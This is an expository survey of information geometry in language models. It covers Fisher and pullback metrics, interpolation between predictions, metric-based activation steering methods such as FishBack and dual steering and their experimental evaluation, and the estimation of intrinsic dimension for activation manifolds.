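$H$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. Statisticians call it the Fisher information matrix, and the rule it gives for measuring small steps is the Fisher metric. A step $\Delta$ changes the score of each token $y$ by $\Delta\cdot\gamma(y)$, and $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ is the variance of these changes under the same weights. A step that raises every score equally therefore has length zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

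Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Their average is (0.89, 0.08), and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.1179&-0.0612\\-0.0612&0.0936\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Step | Changes in the three scores | KL from the formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.00045 | 0.00040 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
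| (1, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2 | 0.045 | 0.145 |

The two short steps have the same Euclidean length, but the second changes the prediction almost four times as much. The first raises the scores of both likely tokens together, so only the token at 1% loses much. The second moves the scores of the two likely tokens apart. The formula is very inaccurate for steps ten times as long. It gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the same value, although the exact divergence is seven times larger for (−1, −1), which raises the probability of the unlikely token.

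The causal inner product is a special case. It gives the displacement $\bar\lambda=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma$ the squared length $\bar\gamma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma=\bar\lambda^\top\Sigma\bar\lambda$. Since $\Sigma$ is the covariance with every token weighted equally, it equals $H$ when the model predicts all tokens with equal probability. The causal inner product therefore measures displacements as if the prediction were uniform, which it never is for a real prompt.

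Like lengths under the causal inner product, lengths under the Fisher metric do not change if we stretch the final activations and adjust the unembedding to compensate, or if we add the same vector to every unembedding vector.

### Chentsov's theorem

One could also compare predictions by the ordinary distance between their lists of probabilities. A rise from 1% to 2% would then count as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. The Fisher metric, written in terms of probabilities, gives a small change $dp$ the squared length

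$$\sum_y \frac{dp(y)^2}{p(y)},$$

so the first rise contributes fifty times as much as the second.

A theorem by the mathematician N. N. Chentsov gives a reason for preferring this rule. Imagine that a token has two spellings and that the model uses the first 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. Seeing which spelling appears reveals nothing about the prompt, so counting the spellings as separate tokens should not change any distance. Under the Fisher metric it doesn't, because

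$$\frac{(0.3\,dp)^2}{0.3\,p}+\frac{(0.7\,dp)^2}{0.7\,p}=\frac{dp^2}{p}.$$

The ordinary squared distance would shrink from $dp^2$ to $0.58\,dp^2$. Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that all such splits leave unchanged.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) sketches the proof. If all outcomes are equally likely, symmetry leaves a single free constant. Splitting outcomes then connects this case to every distribution with rational probabilities. For example, outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become six equally likely ones if we split the first into three equal parts and the second into two. Continuity extends the result to the remaining distributions.

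The theorem applies to probability distributions, so it applies to activations only through the predictions they produce. It also treats tokens as unrelated labels, so moving probability from "dog" to "puppy" counts as the same distance as moving it from "dog" to "carburettor", if "puppy" and "carburettor" start out equally likely. Picozzi acknowledges that describing movement between separate sets of tokens would also require a distance between the tokens themselves.

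### The pullback metric at earlier layers

Researchers usually steer at earlier layers, where an activation $h$ still has to pass through the rest of the network before it becomes the final activation. For a small step $\delta$, the final activation changes by approximately $J\delta$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each coordinate of the final activation responds to each coordinate of $h$. Replacing $\Delta$ by $J\delta$ gives

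$$D\approx\tfrac12\,(J\delta)^\top H\,(J\delta)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top HJ.$$

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula to choose steering vectors. $G$ is a pullback metric, which measures a step at one layer by the change it causes at the output. Suppose, in the three-token example, the later layers turn the step (0.1, 0) into (0.1, 0.1) and the step (0, 0.1) into (0.1, −0.1). The two steps then have divergences of about 0.00045 and 0.0017, although nothing at the earlier layer distinguishes the two axes.

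Some directions have length zero under $G$. Just before the final normalisation, the direction of the activation itself is one of them, because RMSNorm removes any rescaling. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of independent directions with nonzero length, which is the smaller of the model's width and its vocabulary size minus one. For LLaMA-2 7B the limit is 4,096, the model's full width, so it allows every direction at a single position to have nonzero length.

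A few directions have most of the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is the number of equally important directions that would have the same entropy as the actual ones. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 at the layers tested. For these two models, Wang and colleagues used only the 50 strongest directions and only prompts for which three verb forms together received at least 70% of the probability. A prediction concentrated on a few tokens has a covariance concentrated in a few directions, so typical prompts may well give higher numbers.

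For GPT-2 Small they also report that even the closest multiple of the ordinary metric differs from $G$ by more than 97%. This is less extreme than it sounds, since their formula gives 95% for a metric that weights a tenth of the dimensions equally and the others not at all.

### Two kinds of straight line between predictions

The Fisher metric measures small steps, but one may also want to know what lies between two predictions that are far apart. Park and colleagues show that softmax gives two natural answers, because each prediction has two sets of coordinates. The first is the final activation $\lambda$. The second is the average unembedding vector under the prediction,

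$$\phi(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma\mid\lambda].$$

If the unembedding vectors still span the whole space after centring, $\lambda$ and $\phi$ each determine the other. Straight lines can be defined in either set of coordinates, which is why mathematicians call this geometry dually flat. But a line that is straight in one set is generally curved in the other.

Primal interpolation follows the straight line between two final activations. Each score along the line is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so the probabilities at the halfway point are proportional to $\sqrt{P_0(y)P_1(y)}$. This favours tokens that are fairly likely under both predictions. Dual interpolation follows the straight line between the two average vectors. If the model can represent an equal mixture of the two predictions, the halfway point gives that mixture, $\tfrac12P_0(y)+\tfrac12P_1(y)$.

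An example with three tokens shows the difference. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 90% to "Paris", 1% to "Berlin" and 9% to "the" after one prompt, and 1% to "Paris", 90% to "Berlin" and 9% to "the" after another.

| Halfway between the two predictions | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal interpolation | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Dual interpolation | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |
| Shortest path under the Fisher metric | 43% | 43% | 14% |

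"The" is the only token with more than a negligible probability in both predictions, and primal interpolation more than triples its probability. The table includes the last row because the literature calls both straight lines "geodesics", although Park and colleagues note that neither is a shortest path. The shortest path is an arc of a circle when the square roots of the probabilities are plotted.

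Park and colleagues explain the difference between the two lines by the asymmetry of the KL divergence. A point on the primal line minimises a weighted sum of the divergences from itself to the two ends. That sum is large if the point gives high probability to a token that is very unlikely at even one end, so the point behaves like "and". A point on the dual line minimises a weighted sum of the divergences from the two ends to itself. It must therefore give some probability to any token that is likely at either end, so it behaves like "or".

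They illustrate this with Gemma-3-4B and with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Halfway along the primal line from "a black dog" to "a white dog", an image of a black-and-white dog was much more probable than at either end. The algebra guarantees that such a line favours shared outputs, but not that those outputs make sense as a combination of the captions, which a few examples only begin to test.

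Dual interpolation matches the mixture exactly in the three-token example because two dimensions are enough to represent any prediction over three tokens. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it cannot produce most mixtures of its predictions. Dual interpolation then gives the softmax prediction closest to the mixture, measured by the divergence from the mixture to the prediction. Adding a fixed vector to the final activation, the most common form of steering, moves the activation along a primal straight line.

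### How well the metric predicts measured changes

Picozzi used $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ to predict the KL divergence before each intervention, then compared the prediction with the divergence measured afterwards. The test covered 99 cases in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with interventions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted scale.

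We learn little about language models in particular from this close agreement, because calculus guarantees it for small enough steps in any smooth network, including one with random weights. The check establishes that the computation is correct, and that some steps are small enough for the formula to hold but large enough to measure despite rounding errors.

A more demanding test uses steps whose size the experimenter does not choose. Picozzi used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature vectors, to remove single features from activations in Pythia-410M, a kind of change that researchers make in practice. Over 303 removals, the divergence predicted by the metric had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the removed feature alone. Most of the ranking was therefore easy to predict,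 though the metric still improved on feature strength.

The metric is less accurate for larger steps. Picozzi also used it to predict how much less one steering direction would disturb the output than another. The measured advantage was 92% of the prediction for the smallest interventions and 76% for interventions ten times as large.

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested much larger steps by replacing whole words. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank, made 50 versions of each by changing one token, and pulled the Fisher metric back to the input token vectors. For each pair of versions, they compared several distances with a symmetric form of the KL divergence between the predictions for the first token of the reply. The table gives the average rank correlation among versions of the same message.

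| Distance between two versions | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance between input vectors | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one version | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the Fisher metric at both versions | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length of the straight line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The last row comes from evaluating the metric at six points on the line and adding up the lengths. The metric at the starting point alone lacks much of this information. When Cavanagh and colleagues used only the metric at the original message to predict the effect of each edit, it did about as well as ordinary distance in Qwen3-0.6B (0.22 against 0.21) and better in GPT-2 Small (0.35 against 0.06).

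One message read "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B reply in French, the largest change in output among the 50 edits. This edit ranked second by the length of the line, 26th by the metric at the original message, and 32nd by ordinary distance.

The high correlations in the last row also follow partly from calculus. The length of the line adds up all the prediction's movement along the way, so when computed exactly it is at least the distance between the endpoints. The result shows that the extra movement between two versions of a message isn't enough to spoil the ranking. The method doesn't save computation, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge, because it takes six derivative computations per pair, while running the model once on each version gives the exact divergence.

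The metric was larger in the middle of these lines than at the ends, by a factor of about 1.6 in Qwen3-0.6B and about 4 in GPT-2 Small. Cavanagh and colleagues say this is because a point between two token vectors is not a real token. The softmax function may contribute too. With only two possible tokens, the variance that determines the metric is 0.001 when one token has a probability of 99.9% and 0.25 when both are equally likely. Estimating the divergence between these two predictions from the metric at the 99.9% prediction gives 0.024, while the exact value is 0.69.

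This may also explain an observation in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). As the researchers moved the final activation along a straight line, the KL divergence stayed low and then rose abruptly, even though only the unembedding and the softmax came afterwards. They suspected that the abrupt rise was an artefact of the KL divergence or the softmax.

Earlier layers may also add a real effect. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), activations from ordinary text resist small perturbations, more so in some directions than in others. Researchers use the term "activation plateau" for a region where small perturbations have little effect. On a plateau, the metric correctly assigns small steps a short length, but it doesn't measure how far away the edge is.

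### One prompt, one token and one total

The metric has to be recomputed for every prompt. If the three tokens in the worked example had probabilities of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, the step (0.1, 0.1) would produce a divergence of about 0.011 and the step (0.1, −0.1) a divergence of about 0.0013, which reverses their order. The angle between two directions also changes with the prompt. A claim that two concepts are at right angles under this metric therefore needs a specified prompt, or a set of prompts over which to average $G$.

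Because $G$ depends on the prompt, the geometry is more than a change of coordinates. At a single prompt, one could stretch the coordinates until $G$ matched the ordinary metric in every direction that has a nonzero length, but the same stretch would generally fail at another prompt.

A more serious limitation is that $G$ only covers the next token. Suppose a chat model starts nearly every reply with "Sure". An activation that leads to a poem about the sea and one that leads to a poem about war then give almost the same prediction at the end of the prompt, so they count as nearly identical under $G$. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that its measurements capture the immediate change in the output, not control over longer text. Cavanagh and colleagues likewise tested only the first token of each reply.

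The metric could be defined over a hundred tokens instead of one. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole continuations is the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over continuations drawn from the first distribution. Researchers would have to choose how many tokens to include and sample enough continuations to estimate the average.

The divergence is also a single total, and very different changes can have the same total. In one experiment in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification*, halving the activation along thousands of minor directions and scrambling roughly four directions that help to separate predictions both produced a KL divergence of around 0.047. If a "truthfulness" direction is long under $G$, small steps along it change the next-token probabilities a lot, but one must still check which tokens become more likely to see whether the change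 has anything to do with truth.

A model may encode a fact that has no effect on the next token. The direction for that fact then has a length near zero under $G$, even if a probe can read the fact accurately. Because $G$ is built from the output, its close relation to the output is not evidence about how the model represents concepts.

Calculus does not establish whether directions that change the output little according to $G$ still do so when the steps are long enough for useful steering. Wang and colleagues examined this in a small artificial softmax model, for which they could compute the best direction exactly. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy, yet the direction from the metric had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best one. The metric can thus give a good direction even when it is wrong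 about the size of a change, at least in a model this simple.

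## Steering with a metric taken from the model's output

Many vectors can make a model write "runs" instead of "run", and they differ in what else they change. One way to choose between them is to use the pullback metric, which measures the length of a step by its effect on the next-token prediction. If it is the right metric for steering, the shortest step under it that reaches a given target should cause less off-target change than the shortest step under ordinary distance.

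### The least-cost step

Suppose that a probe $\beta$ on the final activation gives a score for the concept, and let $q$ be the gradient of that score at the activation we want to change. At the final activation, $q$ is just $\beta$. At an earlier layer it is $J^\top\beta$, since a small step $\delta$ there moves the final activation by $J\delta$. Raising the score by $\rho$ requires $q\cdot\delta=\rho$, and Wang and colleagues look for the cheapest step that does so:

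$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad q\cdot\delta=\rho.$$

At the minimum, no change to $\delta$ that keeps $q\cdot\delta$ fixed can lower the cost. The slope of the cost, $G\delta$, must therefore be parallel to $q$, which gives

$$\delta^\ast=\frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q.$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix, the step becomes $\rho\,q/\|q\|^2$, a multiple of the gradient. This is ordinary steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector. Most steering methods add a vector estimated from examples rather than the gradient, so they differ from the smallest step under $G$ in both direction and metric.

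Suppose a model with three tokens is given the prompt "He is my". "Father" has the unembedding vector (−1, 0) and a probability of 81%, "mother" has (1, 0) and 1%, and "friend" has (0, 1) and 18%. The probe for male→female is (1, 0). Ordinary steering adds (0.1, 0), which lowers the score of "father", raises that of "mother" and leaves that of "friend" unchanged. This step has a KL divergence of about 0.0009. The step that changes the probe by the same amount with the least KL divergence, about 0.0002, is roughly (0.1, −0.098). It lowers the scores of "father" and "friend" almost equally, so the odds between them hardly change, and "mother" becomes more likely relative to both.

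For small steps, the ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{(q^\top G\,q)\,(q^\top G^{-1}q)}{(q\cdot q)^2},$$

or 4.6 in the example. It is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if $q$ is an eigenvector of $G$. The least-cost step therefore wins by construction when steps are small enough. Experiments have to show how large the advantage is in real models, and whether it survives steps long enough to be useful and appears in the off-target part of the prediction.

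### Dual steering at the final activation

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* extends the small step to a whole path. Its starting point is that a probe and a displacement are different kinds of object, so the sum $\lambda+t\beta$ depends on the coordinates. When the coordinates change, the average unembedding vector $\phi=\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ changes in the same way as a probe does. Park and colleagues therefore add the probe there:

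$$\phi(\lambda_t)=\phi(\lambda_0)+t\,\beta.$$

They call this dual steering. Over a short distance, it is the same as the least-cost step, because a small step $\Delta$ in the final activation changes $\phi$ by $H\Delta$. In the three-token example, $\phi$ is the pair (P(mother) − P(father), P(friend)), so moving $\phi$ along (1, 0) changes only the first number.

| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
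| Before steering | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Ordinary steering to equal odds of "father" and "mother" | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Dual steering to equal odds | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The method is based on a theorem about which final activation, among all those with a given probe value, gives the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. The gradient of this divergence is $\phi(\lambda)-\phi(\lambda_0)$. At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that leaves the probe value unchanged, so it is a multiple of $\beta$. The minimum, if it exists, therefore lies on the dual path.

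This concerns the total change, which includes the intended one. To say something about off-target change, Park and colleagues assume that the concept factorises from the rest of the prediction. All matched pairs must have the same odds: if "mother" is a quarter as likely as "father", then "aunt" must be a quarter as likely as "uncle". The divergence then splits into two terms,

$$D(P_0\|P)=m_0\,D(P_0^W\|P^W)+D(P_0^Z\|P^Z),$$

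where $m_0$ is the original probability of all the paired words together, $P^W$ is the split between male and female, and $P^Z$ is the prediction with each pair merged into one item. The probe must also determine $P^W$ exactly. Every point with the target probe value then has the same first term, and minimising the total minimises the off-target term.

Both assumptions are strong. Park and colleagues tested the assumption about the probe and found that it fails. At the same probe value, activations on the dual path usually gave the target concept a lower probability than activations from ordinary text did. This is not very surprising, since nothing in the method keeps the activation near the ones ordinary text produces.

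Tests of dual steering used Gemma-3-4B, with three changes of verb form and a change from English to French, and the image model MetaCLIP-2, with concept changes such as cat to dog. One prompt for Gemma ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through the change from base verbs to third-person verbs, ordinary steering gave a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". For "a photo of one cat", ordinary steering temporarily ranked a picture of both a cat and a dog first.

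On average, dual steering also caused less off-target divergence and better preserved the ranking of off-target tokens. But the steering vector in the main plots is the difference between two averages of $\phi$, which is probe-like and therefore the worst case for ordinary steering. Park and colleagues also tried the difference between two average final activations, which is a displacement and much closer to what people use in practice. With this vector, ordinary steering kept off-target divergence low for several concepts, although it still disturbed the ranking more than dual steering did.

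### The regularisation term and the choice of coordinates

The average $\phi$ cannot take every value. It always lies among the unembedding vectors, so adding a large multiple of the probe may lead to a point that corresponds to no prediction. Park and colleagues avoid this by taking small steps in the final activation along the solution $v$ of

$$(H+\alpha I)\,v=\beta,$$

and recomputing $H$ after each one. The term $\alpha I$ is necessary because a model may give nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle". $H$ then contains almost no variation between male and female words, and $H^{-1}\beta$ is enormous or undefined. With the extra term, the first steps spread the probability over more tokens until female words contribute to $H$.

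But $I$ is the Euclidean metric, and adding it brings back some of the dependence on coordinates that the output-based metric was meant to remove. Picozzi measured this at the final activation of Pythia-410M by changing the coordinates and solving for the steering direction again. The direction stayed the same to within rounding error when $I$ was transformed along with the coordinates, but differed by a median of 123% of its length when the identity matrix was used in the new coordinates instead.

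The problem is smaller at the layers where people usually steer. In a model with RMSNorm, the only permitted change of coordinates at these layers that affects $I$ is a common rescaling. Wang and colleagues handle this by setting $\alpha$ to the median positive eigenvalue of $G$, which rescales with the units. Their regularised step is therefore well defined for Llama and Qwen models, while a step with a fixed $\alpha$ at the final activation is not.

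### FishBack: the same idea at earlier layers

Wang and colleagues built FishBack, a method that uses the pullback metric to steer at earlier layers. They tested it on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", to "running" and to "ran". The prompts came from web text, at positions where the three most likely next tokens were all forms from the concept's word pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. The researchers used each method to raise the target form's share among these words to 30, 50, 70 and 90%. They compared off-target divergence at the exact point where each method reached a target, so that steering less would not give a method a better result.

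The table gives the median ratio of another method's off-target divergence to FishBack's and, in brackets, the share of cases that FishBack won. Contrastive activation addition adds the difference between two average activations. The last row uses whichever of five existing methods did best in each case, though nobody could know in advance which one that would be. For the two larger models, the numbers cover only early and middle layers.

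| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| FishBack with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The middle row isolates the effect of the geometry, because the Euclidean version uses the same gradient, updates and calibration as FishBack and leaves out only the metric's correction. Its ratios show that the correction helps moderately. Contrastive activation addition uses a different vector and never updates it, whereas FishBack recomputes the gradient of the concept score as it steers, so either difference could explain the results in the first row.

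The ratio of 2.45 for Qwen3-8B describes only a minority of cases. A case counts only if both methods reach the target, and at the two layers in question the Euclidean version reached 36% and 23% of targets, compared with 75% and 68% for FishBack. On GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, both methods reached nearly all targets, so the ratios of 1.30 and 1.79 are more representative.

FishBack modifies the optimal step given by the formula. When the metric $G$ is very uneven, that step can change the concept so little per unit of length that it would have to be impractically long. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the cosine between the step and the gradient, at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and use the metric only to choose the rest of the direction. In the larger models, the regularised formula gave directions with median cosines of 0.68 to 0.87, so FishBack's steps point further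 from the gradient than the formula's. Because of these changes, the experiment supports using the metric more than it supports the formula.

I have more doubts about the measure of off-target change. It takes only the tokens outside the concept's word pairs, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and compares them before and after steering. If steering doubled the probability of every such token, the measure would be zero. In the "father" and "friend" example it would be zero for both methods, although ordinary steering raises "friend" from 18% to 50%. Wang and colleagues justify the measure by saying that the concept's words have only a small share of the probability, but their selection rule requires those words to have at least 70%. The results therefore cover only the relative odds within the remaining 30% or less, and omit any probability that moves from the concept's words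 to other tokens.

### Late layers and the cost of computation

FishBack's advantage mostly disappears at about three quarters of the depth of the larger models. Wang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of concept and comparison method in each model at this depth. The advantage was significant in one combination for Llama-3-8B, compared with 10 at the middle layer, and in two for Qwen3-8B, compared with 18. They attribute the loss to a more even metric, which leaves less to correct. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest measured eigenvalue fell from 18,000 to 2,900 between the two layers, but not Llama-3-8B, where it fell only from 4,000 to 3,900. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage was most consistent at the last layer tested.

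Another comparison shows that the metric has to match the layer where it is applied. Wang and colleagues took the Fisher metric of the final activation, which dual steering uses, and applied it unchanged at earlier layers. Its off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's in GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times FishBack's in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B had too few usable cases. In GPT-2 Small, the final-activation metric also did worse than the Euclidean metric at three of four layers, so using a non-Euclidean metric is not enough to improve steering.

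The calculation takes much more compute than adding a stored vector. Computing $G$ in full is infeasible for a model with 8 billion parameters, so FishBack approximates it by its 50 strongest directions. Changing the prediction of a single token this way takes about as much compute as 280 partial runs of the model, plus about two more for each of 30 steps. Dual steering needs no derivatives of earlier layers, but it must solve a new system of equations at every step. Park and colleagues kept this manageable by using only the 20,000 most likely tokens out of about 262,000.

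### Picozzi's steering and editing experiments

Picozzi reports much larger advantages. Across 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and three steering objectives, ordinary gradient steps caused on average 11.8 times as much off-target divergence as steps chosen using the metric a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1 times as much halfway, and 6.6 times as much at three quarters. Ratios computed beforehand from the metric were close to the measured ones, which had a median of 97% of the prediction. Computing the ratio first therefore indicates where the extra computation is worthwhile.

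The interventions in that test were small, which favours a method based on small steps. But an experiment on editing facts gave a similar factor for a large change. Picozzi took 30 facts from CounterFact, a collection of statements for testing edits, and computed one vector per fact that made GPT-2 prefer a new answer. Each edit raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5, which multiplies its odds by about 148. The Euclidean edits changed the other tokens' probabilities 10.6 times as much on average as the edits using the output metric, and did worse for all 30 facts. Both methods used the same rule to decide which prompts should receive an edit, so the experiment doesn't test whether the vectors themselves would leave unrelated facts alone.

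The difference between the factor of ten here and 1.3 for GPT-2 Small in FishBack probably has several causes, including the choice of prompts. Park and colleagues point out that ordinary steering does well when nearly all the probability is already on the concept's word pairs, because there is little else to disturb. FishBack selects prompts that come close to this condition. Its fixed cosine and its insensitivity to leakage may also reduce the ratio.

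Computing a new direction for every prompt is impractical, so Picozzi also tried reusing one. For each of two objectives, preferring true statements and avoiding flattery, Picozzi computed the gradient from four prompts. The metric, which represents the behaviour to protect, was averaged over four unrelated reference prompts. In four models, the resulting vector shifted the average over eight new prompts in the right direction in every setting. On continuations of the reference prompts, it caused about a third to a sixth as much divergence as a Euclidean vector.

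This goes beyond verb forms and single tokens, but the evidence is limited. The continuations came from the same four prompts used to compute the metric, so they don't show that other behaviour is safe. The changes were also small. Log-odds rose by at most 0.2 (about a 22% increase in odds) on the prompts used to compute the gradient. On two small chat models, where each prompt had its own direction, off-target divergence on neutral prompts was 8 to 74 times lower than with Euclidean steps when steering away from flattery, and 4 to 550 times lower when steering writing style.

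### Scoring by the quantity being minimised

Most of these comparisons measure success by some form of the KL divergence, which the method also minimises. A lower score therefore shows that the optimisation works, but it is less clear that a user would notice any benefit. The divergence also gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely before steering. If an unwanted token rises from 0.001% to 1% and all the others fall in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.01. A step chosen to minimise the divergence can therefore make a rare but harmful continuation a thousand times more likely while keeping the divergence small. The ranking measure in the dual steering experiments is a partial check, but it too gives the most weight to tokens that were likely before steering.

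A test with a different measure of success comes from Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They steer whole answers by adding a separate vector $u_t$ to the final activation at each position $t$. The method samples answers, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the vectors to raise the reward minus a penalty

$$\tfrac12\sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\,u_t,$$

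where $\bar F_t$ is the Fisher metric at position $t$, averaged over answers from the unsteered model. For small vectors, the slope of this penalty agrees with that of the KL divergence between whole answers, including the effect of each token on later ones.

On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that the code passes, the best steered answer from a model with 1.2 billion parameters passed 73.9% of tests on average. The best of the same number of unsteered answers passed 70.3%. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 76.1% with steering and 73.9% without, and for Llama-3-8B both were 73.3%. These gains are small for a procedure that generates 256 answers per problem, or 1,024 for Llama-3-8B. They also don't show that the metric is responsible, because the baseline uses no steering at all.

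Entesari and colleagues did compare penalties for the smallest model on 100 open-ended questions, which a reward model scored.

| Penalty | Reward | KL divergence, summed over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher metric | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| KL divergence itself, estimated from samples | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Ordinary squared length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| No steering, best of 256 answers | 8.89 | – |

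The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty with less than a third of the divergence, although the difference in reward is small compared with the spread of about 3 points between questions. The comparison with the penalty on ordinary length is not informative, because that penalty almost stopped the steering (the divergence was 0.92) and a weaker one might have done better. FishBack avoids this problem by comparing methods at the same target, but nobody has yet done this for whole answers with a score other than the divergence.

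## Manifolds: whether activations lie on curves and surfaces

A steering method can move an activation to any point in the space, including points that no text would produce. The activations that texts do produce may fill only a small part of the space, which researchers often describe as a manifold. One example is the claim that the weekdays form a circle. It is hard to decide what evidence would count against such claims, but testing them requires it.

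### Intrinsic dimension and tangent space

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. A circle is a manifold because any short enough piece of it is almost straight. A figure of eight is not, because four arms meet at the crossing no matter how far you zoom in. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small piece of it. A circle and a helix both have intrinsic dimension one, although the circle takes up two dimensions of the surrounding space and the helix takes up three. Principal component analysis counts the dimensions a set takes up, so it overstates the intrinsic dimension of anything curved.

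The tangent space at a point contains the directions that run along the manifold there. On a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the tangent direction at (1, 0) is (0, 1). A step of 0.1 in this direction ends 0.005 outside the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside. The directions at right angles to the tangent space make up the normal space. For a curve in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the tangent space has one dimension and the normal space has 4,095.

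### What a finite set of points can show

A smooth curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and it can pass through any finite set of points if it may bend sharply enough. We therefore cannot prove from a collection of activations that a model's activations lie on a manifold. More data does not help, because a model with a maximum prompt length has finitely many possible prompts, so even the complete set of its activations is finite. The manifold is an idealisation, and the useful question is whether a smooth shape with few dimensions and limited bending describes the activations well at a given scale.

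One way to limit the bending is to require a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Sharp bends make the reach small, and so do separate parts that almost touch. Setting a minimum reach makes the claim testable, because the data could vary in ways that no manifold with at least that reach allows. If the data don't vary in those ways, they are consistent with the claim, but also with many other shapes.

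### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

A common estimator of intrinsic dimension uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second-nearest, $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that extends to the second-nearest, so for any $x\ge1$

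$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>x\right)=P\!\left(r_1<\frac{r_2}{x}\right)=x^{-d}.$$

The average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is then $1/d$, so dividing 1 by the average observed in the data gives an estimate of $d$. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. The table shows the calculation for five invented points.

| Point | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_2/r_1$ | $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ |
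|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.693 |

The logarithms average 0.328, which gives a dimension of about 3.05. The standard error is roughly $d/\sqrt n$, or 1.4 here, so real studies need many more points.

The estimator assumes a random sample. If the average activations for the seven weekdays sat at the corners of a regular heptagon, each day would have two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance. Every logarithm would then be zero and the estimated dimension would be infinite, so the estimator can't help decide whether the weekdays lie on a curve.

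The measured dimension also depends on scale. Points scattered over a long, narrow strip look two-dimensional if the distances between neighbours are much smaller than the strip's width, and one-dimensional if they are much larger. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of language models in which activations had far fewer dimensions than the space around them, and the number changed from layer to layer. The "dimension of the model's representations" is therefore not a single, well-defined quantity.

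### A test of four tables of token vectors

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the input token vectors of four open models. For each token, it counts how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$. The slope estimates the dimension $d$, because the count grows as $r^d$.

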